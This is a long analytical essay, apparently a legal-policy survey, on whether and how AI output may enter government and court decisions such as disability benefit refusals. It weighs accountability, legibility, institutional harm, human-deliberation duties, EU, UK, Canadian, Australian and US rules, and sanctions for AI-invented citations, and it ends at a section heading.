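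This view starts from the sociologist Max Weber's picture of bureaucracy as a chain of people who answer to one another, which in a democracy ends with elected representatives. Officials accept tight limits on their discretion and in return carry little blame for what they do within the rules. The chain works because officials value their pay, rank and liberty, and the threat of losing them keeps officials to their duties. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose, so making it a link in the chain would break the chain.

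Schmitz and Bryson find it incomplete to call AI just a tool, as many writers do, because a tool serves a particular purpose for its user, while a few global companies now supply general-purpose systems that one agency can use for many tasks. Schmitz and Bryson instead compare AI to the bureaucracy's hierarchy and procedures. A rule about who must countersign a payment affects thousands of decisions, yet no one thinks the rule has moral agency or holds it responsible, and people ask instead who made it.

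From this they derive three conditions for using AI. The agency must keep clear and just lines of human accountability. The people whose work the system supports must be able to verify that it works correctly. And the agency should not introduce AI where it would weaken either its legitimacy or its stewardship, by which they mean its long-term capacity to serve the public. The agency's summarising model fails the second condition if caseworkers have no time to compare the summary with the file. The agency could give them the time or have the model list every document it left out. It would also have to put a named official in charge of rules such as the one-year limit.

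The comparison with procedure has a weakness. If a claim form has no space for a specialist's report, anyone who reads the form can see the omission, and it applies to everybody. A model may omit the report in one file and include it in a very similar one, so it is not enough to inspect the system as one would a form. Schmitz and Bryson's requirement of verification covers this problem, but it is much harder to meet for a language model than for a rule about countersignatures.

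They also identify a loss that clear lines of accountability would not prevent. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they observe that officials correct one another because their moral outlooks differ. Some are strict, others are lenient, and a few will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. If every caseworker relies on the same model, much of that variety may disappear, leaving fewer people who would notice that the refusals looked wrong.

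### Whether legibility produces accountability

Legibility alone does not make a decision accountable, as the grants case shows. The prompt and the chatbot's answers made the government's motive unusually plain, but they came to light only because someone sued, and accountability also required a court with the power to rule the terminations unlawful. A benefit claimant with equally good evidence may be too ill to appeal, or may never meet the other claimants affected by the one-year rule.

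In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) doubts that making agencies easier to understand would change much, even with a vigilant public. Caputo's case that AI can do this assumes that agencies display the reasoning they actually used. Broughel, who is writing mainly about regulation, argues that the public sees processes that are largely formalities while officials shape the decisions elsewhere. Better tools don't change officials' incentives, so an agency may use them to produce better-looking justifications for decisions it would have made anyway.

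In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that agencies might use AI for "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are likely to be necessary. He responds that Congress, courts and the public could also use advanced AI to examine agency decisions directly, which might give agencies a reason to decide better. The argument is plausible for bodies that already have the power to intervene. It offers less to a claimant, because she might learn from a chatbot why the refusal was wrong but would still depend on a tribunal to reverse it.

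Legibility is more useful with software than with people in one respect. Caputo points out that an order to correct an algorithm affects every later case, whereas correcting a biased adjudicator's decision on appeal may not even change how the same adjudicator decides next time. But a court can order a correction to the algorithm only if the law lets it look beyond the single refusal under appeal, and if it can tell from the record that the fault lies in the system.

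### When more records make government harder to follow

Caputo's history of American administrative law is largely about how attempts to make decisions legible, and so accountable, by requiring more documents have gone wrong. Since 1887 each generation of reformers has added requirements for records, reasons and disclosure, and has seldom removed the earlier ones. By 1985 a major environmental regulation could need a technical record, population statistics, computer modelling, public consultation, court review and a White House review of costs and benefits. Each addition made particular decisions easier to check, but together they made the system very hard to understand. Caputo calls the resulting delay, expense and defensive paperwork for agencies and the public a "scrutability tax".

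This burden falls unevenly. Agencies learn to write records that will survive a lawsuit, and well-funded companies learn to fill those records with studies and objections that give them grounds to sue. A construction company that will litigate over an air-quality rule gets the agency's attention, but children with asthma who breathe the air do not. Caputo thinks online publication has not corrected this, because people without the means to take part can only watch.

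AI could worsen the problem by making official text almost effortless to produce. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a ProPublica report that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of drafting regulations. The department's general counsel reportedly wanted rules that were "good enough" and added, "We're flooding the zone."

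Broughel describes a similar loss in comments from the public. A detailed comment on a proposed rule used to take a lot of work to write, so an agency could infer that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. Anyone can now produce one with generative AI. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated. A tribunal can now infer equally little from the length and detail of a refusal letter.

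Caputo replies that, until now, the cost of overseeing government has grown at least as fast as government's complexity. He argues that AI might change this, because checking an answer generally costs less than producing it and agencies could reuse the same audits across many decisions. He says experience could refute this claim. If the cost of auditing rises in step with the complexity of the models, the records he proposes will only add another layer of procedure.

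In the newspaper column *La IA puede complicar la labor pública*, Mahroum cites the safety researcher David Woods, who observed that when a system's capacity improves, organisations soon use the improvement to operate it on a larger scale. If an agency can process twice as many public comments, it may soon receive twice as many. Mahroum reports that people without lawyers brought 16.8 per cent of cases in US federal courts in 2025, up from an average of 11 per cent between 2005 and 2022, and that researchers attribute the increase to AI. Human supervision is harder to expand. Even if AI made each decision easier to check, the total burden on the people responsible could still rise.

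The objection about accumulated records is strongest for regulations, which supply most of Caputo's and Broughel's evidence. Benefit claims are simpler in that their criteria are usually in the statute, and Caputo considers decisions of this type the most tractable for AI. A one-page record could help a claimant and a tribunal a good deal if it showed which criterion she failed, what evidence the official read, what the summary left out, and who can change the rule that counted against her. Full technical logs would still be useful to an auditor, but the agency would not have to send them to the claimant. The last item in the record is the hardest to supply, because the agency cannot name someone who can change the rule unless it has given someone that power.

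## The case for keeping AI out of judgment altogether

An agency that cannot say who controls the one-year rule could solve the problem by removing the model. Caseworkers would read the files and write the letters themselves, as they used to. Several legal scholars have made arguments that would support this, on different grounds. Some hold that AI gradually weakens any institution that relies on it. Others doubt that text written by a machine can have the standing of law, however good it is. Still others hold that the state owes anyone it rules against a decision that another person has thought through. Each claim could be right or wrong independently of the others, and each rules out different uses of AI.

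### Damage to the institution

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, not a particular court or hospital. They argue that AI weakens expertise, deliberation and relationships between colleagues even in ordinary use, as its designers intended, so they do not treat it as a neutral tool that bad leaders misuse.

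Expertise suffers whether the system is right or wrong. If the benefits model summarises files well, caseworkers stop reading medical records, lose the skill, and cannot teach it to new colleagues. If it summarises them badly, caseworkers spend their time correcting its mistakes, or the mistakes reach claimants.

Deliberation suffers because rules become hidden in the software. Officials who apply a rule by hand can argue about it, make exceptions and notice when it is bad, but nobody at the agency ever debated the one-year rule. Relations between colleagues suffer too. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of people who received "workslop", AI-made work that creates more work for others. Of those recipients, 54 per cent came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy.

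Hartzog and Silbey say that AI corrupts decisions such as criminal sentences, bail and benefit calculations. They imagine a taxpayer who receives a bill for $100,000 because the tax authority's new system found that she owed it. The authority does not know exactly how the system reached the figure, but assumes that it is free of bias and error. Nobody has reasons for the figure that she could contest, and she cannot predict whether the system would treat a similar person the same way.

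Schmitz and Bryson's conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy were meant to prevent this. Hartzog and Silbey accept that such safeguards could work in theory, but they doubt that officials under pressure to save money or clear cases will follow them, since resisting the shortcut indefinitely would take "superhuman willpower". They also think even the best deployment would do substantial harm.

In its strongest form, this argument rules out every use of the model in the benefit case. The summary is as objectionable as the draft refusal, because the harm comes from caseworkers no longer doing the reading. The argument would probably still allow a program that books medical examinations. Hartzog and Silbey call for "bright-line rules" and dismiss ethics principles and risk-management guardrails as insufficient, but they don't spell out a ban for courts or agencies. Their examples of practices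 to prohibit outright are facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data.

The argument is a prediction about what happens to an institution over years, and there is little evidence for it in adjudication. Hartzog and Silbey base their claim about the loss of skill on a survey in which knowledge workers reported on their own effort. An agency could test the prediction by having some caseworkers occasionally work without the model and comparing how well they read a file. The argument also concerns AI systems as they are currently designed, and a tool that sent caseworkers back to the medical evidence would avoid some of the harm.

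### Whether a machine's text can be law

*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) asks whether a machine's output would be law in the full sense even if the machine reasoned perfectly. Avery borrows the term "hard problem" from the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguished the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does from the "hard" problem of explaining subjective experience. Bias, error and opacity are easy problems in this sense because people can at least imagine what solving them would involve, whereas a better model would not settle whether its output is law.

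Avery suggests that law's authority may depend on how people make it, whereas in mathematics most people care only whether the answer is correct. He groups the arguments for this view into two families, one of which holds that law consists partly of deliberation between people. If a woman contests a fine in a small-claims court, an AI system might apply the rules to her statement and reach the correct result. But by offering her a hearing, the court also promised that someone would listen, weigh what she said and take responsibility for the result.

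The other group of arguments concerns the judge's own point of view. The legal scholar Joshua Davis argues that moral judgment requires a conscious agent who can hold reasons as his or her own and accept criticism for acting on them. This matters most when the rules don't settle a case and the judge has to choose. Avery presents the argument without fully endorsing it, and notes that if consciousness is an illusion, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested, a machine's lack of it may matter less.

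Avery also tested how people respond to the use of AI in rulings. Participants considered an identically worded court ruling on the use of a public park and were told one of three things about its origin: the court worked alone, it used AI for research, or it had AI research and draft the opinion and merely approved the result. Participants who were told that AI did both the research and the drafting gave the ruling significantly less moral authority and thought it less able to shape moral beliefs and less connected to social norms. AI research alone produced a smaller drop, and similar experiments with legislation gave similar results. Avery cautions that the studies are few, rely mainly on surveys and have modest samples.

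These results show what people think of a ruling, not whether it binds them. People may be mistaken, or they may get used to AI. Avery answers that something is law partly because people respond to it as law, so a text that no longer drew that response might not fully qualify. A legal positivist, who holds that a rule is valid if it comes from an authorised source, would say that a judge's signature is enough to make the ruling law. Avery replies that the signature establishes the ruling's validity but not its legitimacy in the eyes of the people it governs.

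Avery's argument is against AI as an author, so it would forbid both deciding and drafting, although he proposes a field of research, not a ban. The benefit refusal closely resembles the version that participants in the experiment rated lowest. The theory alone would still allow the model to search the file and check dates if an official decided the claim and wrote the letter, but the experiment suggests that a claimant who knew about even this help might respect the letter slightly less. The argument is also stronger for a supreme court's opinion, which later courts will follow, than for a letter that settles one claim.

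### A duty to think about the case

Pasquale makes a narrower claim about what the state owes the person it rules against. He argues that because chatbots can simulate reasoning, the law should in many cases require a human to work out the reasons for the decision in response to that person's arguments.

Pasquale's main example is close to the benefit case. Nevada's employment department planned to have a Google cloud service read the transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit appeals, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling. The department hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale cites experts who warn that a reviewing court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so an error the referee missed might stand.

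Judges and referees have long signed drafts by their clerks, and a defender of the plan could cite this practice. Pasquale answers that clerks apply legal reasoning to a world they have some experience of, including what it is like to lose an income, while a language model predicts the next word. He also thinks the comparison may be irrelevant, because the law sometimes requires decision-makers themselves to engage with a person's submissions, whoever wrote the summary.

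Pasquale makes an exception for decisions that are both simple and low-stakes. A computer may ticket a driver filmed running a red light, or process an application for a sport fishing licence, as long as the person affected can appeal to a human without much delay or travel. He considers such cases relatively rare, and a disability claim is not one of them.

Under Pasquale's argument, the official in the benefit case may not adopt the model's reasons or rely on its summary for evidence that could decide the claim. The model could still help her find the specialist's report, and perhaps put her reasons into clear prose once she had reached them. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, said that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer in a judgment. He explained that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same paragraph.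 Avery sees this as an early case of AI helping to write the law. If Birss's account is right, Pasquale's argument gives little reason to object, because a person had done the reasoning.

### Rules that reserve the thinking to a person

The clearest rule of this kind predates language models and comes from *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case that Pasquale discusses. A minister had to consider representations about land that First Nations women held sacred, and he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues raised by these documents". Others could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not rely on "an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice", because the minister would then be considering "someone else's view of them".

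The rule applies equally to summaries by human assistants and AI models, so it excludes AI only where AI would replace the decision-maker's own reading. It is also based on a statute that required a minister to consider particular material, and a benefits statute may be worded differently. It is unclear, too, how much the decision-maker must read. Pasquale mentions a later Australian case with more than 700 pages of submissions, and thinks that requiring a minister to read them all would be excessive. He would require careful attention to the core arguments and any supporting points that might decide the case. In the claimant's case, this would include the specialist's report.

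English and Australian courts can also strike down a decision if the official relied on technology so heavily that he or she exercised no discretion. American law has no such doctrine. Pasquale notes that comparable American cases require a "satisfactory explanation", and he takes the requirement that an agency "articulate" one to imply thought. But a language model could more easily meet a requirement to explain a decision than a requirement to consider it, because it writes explanations well.

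Legislatures sometimes reserve a task to a human without having thought about AI. In the Australian state of Victoria, the law governing the main civil tribunal requires a tribunal member, the principal registrar or a nominated "person" to convene compulsory conferences. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Is legislative reform necessary for safe use of AI in courts*, the tribunal believes that this law or its rules may need to change if AI is used to help with this task. The commission proposes no legislation for now because most of those it consulted thought it was too early to legislate. Such a rule protects the human role only until someone amends it, whereas laws that allow AI help if a human is meaningfully involved address the use of AI directly.

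### Compared with what?

Human adjudicators also make mistakes and take a long time to decide. Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, made this point in a January 2026 response to Hartzog and Silbey. He argues that they describe courts and universities as these are supposed to work and then compare AI with that ideal. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, summarises the objection as a question: AI destroys institutions compared to what? A person who cannot afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

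The objection is serious for Hartzog and Silbey because their argument rests on consequences. They concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", and that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. If caseworkers already skim files, a model that reads every page might improve decisions even as it erodes caseworkers' skills. Horwitz describes Perlman's approach as ordinary cost-benefit analysis and suggests that Hartzog and Silbey's is closer to a precautionary principle, under which a threat of irreversible disaster justifies action before the evidence is complete. That defence depends on showing that the damage would be irreversible, which is harder to show for caseworkers' skills, since agencies can retrain staff, than for public trust in the courts.

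Human error does not affect Avery's argument in the same way, since he assumes a machine that makes no errors. But if law requires real deliberation, some human rulings also fall short, such as those by judges who sign drafts they have barely read. Avery accepts that human reasoning is partly opaque, but says that hearings and written opinions can reveal it.

Pasquale thinks backlogs mainly make the duty harder to meet, rather than removing it. If a minister has too many cases to consider properly, he says, the state may need more ministers, or Parliament should share the duty among more people. This is a principled answer, but a claimant with no income has to wait while the agency recruits. Pasquale also cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can be a reasonable response to overwork. AI may also save less time than promised. Experts warned that if Nevada's referees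 rushed and missed errors, more claimants would appeal and the backlog could grow.

### A ban that people ignore

Officials can also use AI without telling anyone. Pasquale cites reports that staff of two US federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Mistakes like these raise questions, but the use of AI might go unnoticed in a competent draft. Since many federal employees already have a chatbot at work, a ban might reduce disclosure of AI use more than it reduces the use itself.

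Participants in Avery's experiment thought less of the same ruling when they knew that AI had contributed to it. This suggests one motive for secrecy, since a court may lose authority by disclosing its use of AI. A ban would add another, the risk of discipline. In the benefit case, a caseworker might paste the medical file into a chatbot on her own phone to get a summary. The agency would then have no copy, and a tribunal could not find out what the summary omitted.

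Hidden use weakens the case for a ban based on Hartzog and Silbey's argument, because a caseworker who secretly relies on a chatbot loses the same skills as one who does so openly. A ban could still prevent much of the harm they predict, because an agency cannot easily buy a forbidden system, set a target of five minutes per ruling and cut its staff to match.

A ban on AI in judgment does not settle Avery's question about the standing of AI-made law, even if people obey the ban. If law's authority depends on what the public believes, a ruling secretly drafted by AI keeps its authority until someone exposes how it was made. If authority depends on actual deliberation, the ruling never had any, and the person bound by it had no way of knowing.

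Enforcement is the difficulty for Pasquale, who acknowledges that it may be very hard to establish afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or left them to a machine. Samaha has discussed "thoughtfulness audits", but doubts that auditors could define rubber-stamping or verify it cheaply. A duty to consider the evidence can be enforced without detecting the software, which gives it one practical advantage over a ban. A tribunal that can question the caseworker could ask her what the specialist's report said and why she gave it little weight. A court that reviews only the papers would have to judge from the letter, which the model may have written.

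## The case for admitting AI output that an official adopts

Most legal systems accept that risk and let officials use the software. They treat the model's summary and draft as advice, which has no legal effect until someone with authority adopts it as their own decision. The caseworker need not have written any of the refusal letter, but she must have examined the claim and agree with the result and the grounds for it.

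Adoption demands less than Pasquale's duty, which requires a person to work out the reasons herself. A caseworker may accept reasons the software produced, provided she has tested them against the file. This approach fits the existing law on official advice and gives the claimant a named person to challenge. Its weakness is that the examination takes time and nobody outside the office sees it. Lawmakers have tried several ways to specify how thoroughly an official must examine advice before it counts as her decision.

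### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Decisions that use health data, such as disability decisions, need either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

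Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if any signature counted as human involvement, an agency could exempt every refusal by having someone sign it. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are influential, but they do not bind courts.

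In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a harder case, in which the scoring system and the human decision-maker belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said its customers made the decisions. The court held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in making, performing or ending a contract.

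The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. SCHUFA knew, but it would not have owed her an explanation because its score would not have counted as a decision.

After this ruling, a human's sign-off does not settle who made the decision. If a contractor scores disability claims and the agency refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the contractor may have made an automated decision, even though a caseworker signed each refusal. SCHUFA concerned private contracts, but the court's broad reading of "decision" seems to cover benefits too. It is less clear how heavily an official must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor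 score almost always led to refusal. An official who follows the score in two cases out of three is harder to classify, and OMB's "principal basis" test in the United States has the same problem.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may take such decisions, though the proposal kept the word "solely".

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

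Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the duties of those who build and use AI systems begin before anyone decides a case. High-risk systems under the Act include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, and those that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that warrants rejecting it. The agency or court using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble adds that final decision-making in courts "must remain a human-driven activity".

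None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in benefits and the administration of justice. Until then, a European claimant has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

Even after 2027, an agency could comply with the Act while its officials never overrode an output. The Act requires that a person be able to reject an output, but contains much less on how closely she must examine each case. It also exempts some systems that only perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment, and a contractor might claim this exemption for a program that only summarises files. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which in EU law includes evaluating someone's health by automated means. So the contractor's duties could depend on whether a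 summary of medical records evaluates the claimant's health or just reports it.

### The British and Canadian tests

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful, provided the organisation informs the person and lets her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on health data and other sensitive information, so the degree of human involvement still matters for a disability claim.

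Parliament did not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations listing cases that do or do not qualify. A caseworker who reads the two-page summary and glances over the draft has some involvement, but if the summary omits the specialist's report, she cannot form her own view of it. Her involvement is then hard to call meaningful on the point that decided the claim.

In Canada, the rules vary with the stakes. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in 2025, covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. A federal department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, where the effects are minor or fairly easy to reverse, but a person must make the final decision at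 the upper two.

The directive applies even to systems that only assist with decisions, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official sign off. This is an advantage over Article 22. However, each department answers the questionnaire about its own system. The directive is also an internal government policy, so it gives claimants no right they can enforce themselves. It does not cover courts or provincial agencies, and it does not specify how making a final decision differs from approving one.

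### When a statute makes the computer's decision the official's

Some legislatures attribute a computer's decision to an official without requiring the official to adopt it. Under Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats those decisions as the department head's own. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an authorised officer is responsible for its operation.

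Under a deeming clause, the claimant knows whose decision it is, and the agency can't disown a refusal by blaming the software. But the clause doesn't ensure that an official considered her claim. This matters little when the law leaves nothing to judge, as with a pension rate that follows from age and contributions, because any official can redo the calculation and defend the result. German law allows fully automated administrative acts only where legislation permits them and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. This would exclude a decision about whether a damaged back rules out desk work.

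The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) depended on the ordinary meaning of "decision", and no deeming clause applied. Pintarich owed tax and interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. The official did not check the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, and the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

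Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Nobody had concluded that the office should waive the interest, so the letter was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change as agencies automate more of their work, and that people should be able to rely on what an authority sends them. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal.

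Here, a rule requiring human thought let the agency avoid being bound by its own letter, although such a rule sounds like a protection for citizens. Suppose the benefits model drafted an award and a caseworker sent it unread. Without a deeming clause, the claimant could lose the money on the same reasoning. If the letter were a refusal, she could argue that her claim was still undecided, but she might then have nothing to appeal against. It would be fairer to hold the agency to whatever it sends out, while letting the claimant have a refusal set aside if nobody examined her case. That would require both deeming, to establish whose decision it is, and adoption, to establish whether it should stand.

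### A proposed test for US environmental reviews

American federal agencies have no general equivalent of Article 22. A recent law article proposes an Attribution and Adoption Test for their environmental reviews. OwnYourAI's *Who Speaks for the Algorithm?*, an AI vendor's summary of the article, sets out what an agency would have to do.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The resulting statements are long, and researchers are already testing AI systems that draft parts of them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (June 2026), a US government laboratory, described a benchmark of 102 test cases from published reviews. The benchmark evaluates systems that write specific subsections and cite the original documents so that experts can check the drafts.

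Courts have meanwhile become more willing to trust these reviews. In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer to agencies' judgements under NEPA. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reports that they defer on nearly every aspect of the process, although an agency can still lose if it breaches a specific requirement or fails to explain its approach reasonably in the record. The premise of the proposed test is that a court can defer to an agency's judgement only if the agency made one. A court would therefore ask first whether the analysis is the agency's own, and then whether it is scientifically sound.

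To pass, an agency must show that its staff understood the analysis, decided to rely on it and will answer for it. The agency must also be able to trace the data, confirm that the model suits the local setting, explain how the model works and disclose how uncertain the results are. Finally, it must tell the public early that it plans to use AI, label the AI-assisted material and respond to comments about it.

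In one of the article's hypothetical cases, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is deciding whether to approve a gas pipeline and uses a contractor's machine-learning model to estimate the pipeline's lifetime greenhouse gas emissions. If no official has documented a review of the model or its settings, the commission fails the test and a court might send the approval back. It passes if a named internal team examines the data, adjusts figures such as the rate of methane leakage, records who made each change and formally adopts the result. The commission can therefore prove adoption by showing where its staff changed the contractor's defaults, although a team might examine a good model closely and find nothing to change.

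The emphasis on documents suits American law. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have generally refused to let litigants question officials about how they reached a decision, so a judge can usually look for evidence of adoption only in the record.

However, the test blurs its own distinction between attribution and reliability. Tracing data and disclosing uncertainty are mostly ways to check whether a model is reliable, and an agency can take full responsibility for an unreliable one. A defender of the test could answer, persuasively, that an official who doesn't know how uncertain an estimate is has not really judged it. But then adoption already includes some inquiry into reliability.

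The ten requirements might be manageable in a pipeline review that takes years, but in a benefits office they would add to what Caputo calls the scrutability tax. The proposal is also partly out of date, because it was meant to fill gaps in a 2024 OMB memorandum that OMB has since replaced and in White House environmental regulations that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025.

### The signature on a court filing

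Lawyers have worked under a rule of adoption for decades. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies, among other things, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims, no matter who drafted the document. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, which a federal judge in Brooklyn decided on 2 October 2026, a lawyer admitted that he had used AI to find cases and filed them without checking them, and one did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they cite. The judge found a breach of Rule 11 but imposed no penalty, which the rule leaves to the court's discretion.

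Another New York lawyer fared much worse. AI had invented 14 of the 60 cases in one of his briefs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false ones after the court challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who had no part in checking the citations, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

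Penalties like these have not stopped hallucinated citations. The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* counts more than 1,500 instances caught in the United States over three years, more than 650 of them in 2026. In May 2026, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, asked the judiciary to add a line to Rule 11 under which the signer certifies that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited" (Barksdale, 2026). The National Law Review's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI in Court Filings* reports that Florida's Supreme Court had adopted almost the same wording for state courts a day earlier.

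The federal Advisory Committee on Civil Rules had an AI certification on its agenda for 21 October 2026. The committee's papers recommended against one on the grounds that Rule 11 already gives courts the tools they need, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit took the same position in 2024, when it rejected a certification rule of its own and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on 3 November that the judiciary was edging towards shelving its wider work on AI rules.

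Other courts may still require certification. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit proposed that anyone filing a document prepared with generative AI certify that a human has reviewed it, confirmed that the authorities exist, and checked the quotations and the legal analysis. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule* argues that listing specific checks would help people make them part of their work, but concedes that this effect is unproven. The committee's papers are probably right that certification adds little to the legal duty, and a lawyer who ignores the present rule could sign the certification just as carelessly.

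Rule 11 works as well as it does partly because a false citation is easy to expose. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look it up and can do so in minutes. A claimant also has a reason to check, but she may not know that the caseworker never saw her specialist's report, and no database records whether an official weighed it.

Rule 11 doesn't bind judges, who can also sign text without checking it. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case about limits on teaching diversity in public schools. A law clerk used generative AI on a temporary order, and the court issued it with an invented precedent and other fabrications. The judge called the errors "clerical" and said they did not affect his core reasoning. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside a later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge, because an observer might doubt that the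 proceedings were impartial. The errors made it difficult for others to believe that the judge had thought the case through, even if he had.

### What adoption has to include

For the adoption of AI output to mean more than a signature, the official needs time, information, competence, the power to reject the output and a record of what she did. These conditions make a real examination possible, but experiments on human reviewers suggest that they may not guarantee one.

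The employer largely controls how much time an official has to review AI output. Nevada's target of five minutes a ruling would have left a referee no time to read a contested transcript. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-invented citations, but fined only two of them. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the third said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. A caseworker with a daily quota faces the same time pressure every day. If the agency sets the quota, it should answer for reviews that the quota makes impossible.

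The official needs the file as well as the summary. Links from each statement in the summary to a page in the medical records would help, but they would show only what the model used, so she would also need a list of what it left out. She would have to read closely only the evidence that could change the result, as under Pasquale's duty.

A competent official knows the benefit rules, can read medical evidence, and knows how the agency's model tends to fail. Initial training won't be enough if officials lose skills they no longer use, as Hartzog and Silbey predict. Deciding some claims without the model would keep them in practice.

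The official has to be able to refuse a draft in practice as well as in law. If she can accept it with one click but must write a page to reject it, the agency has made agreeing easier. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that bias. She should also be able to report a suspicious pattern, such as the one-year rule, to someone who can suspend it.

The record should date from before the letter goes out, because courts distrust reasons given later. A federal court order published by FindLaw requires lawyers who use AI to attach a certificate that identifies each tool. This helps to trace an error but is not evidence that anybody examined the output. A log of the pages the caseworker opened is slightly better evidence. A sentence or two in her own words on why the specialist's report did not change the result would be better still. A model could write those sentences too, so the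 tribunal should be able to question her about them.

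## The case for admitting AI output that has been shown reliable

Questioning the caseworker can show whether she understood one claim, but not how often the model leaves out an important medical report, because she sees only her own files and nobody has asked her to count the omissions. Supporters of testing start by measuring how often such errors occur. They think an institution should admit AI output into a decision when the system has performed well in tests on enough similar cases, and they give less weight to what an official thought about a particular output.

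A rule that requires AI output to be tested and a rule that requires an official to adopt it can lead to opposite results. For example, an official may carefully examine and adopt a draft from an untested program, or an office may act on a well-tested score that no official has looked at. American courts have a well-developed test of reliability because they have spent decades judging whether expert witnesses' methods work.

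### Conclusions that arrive without an expert

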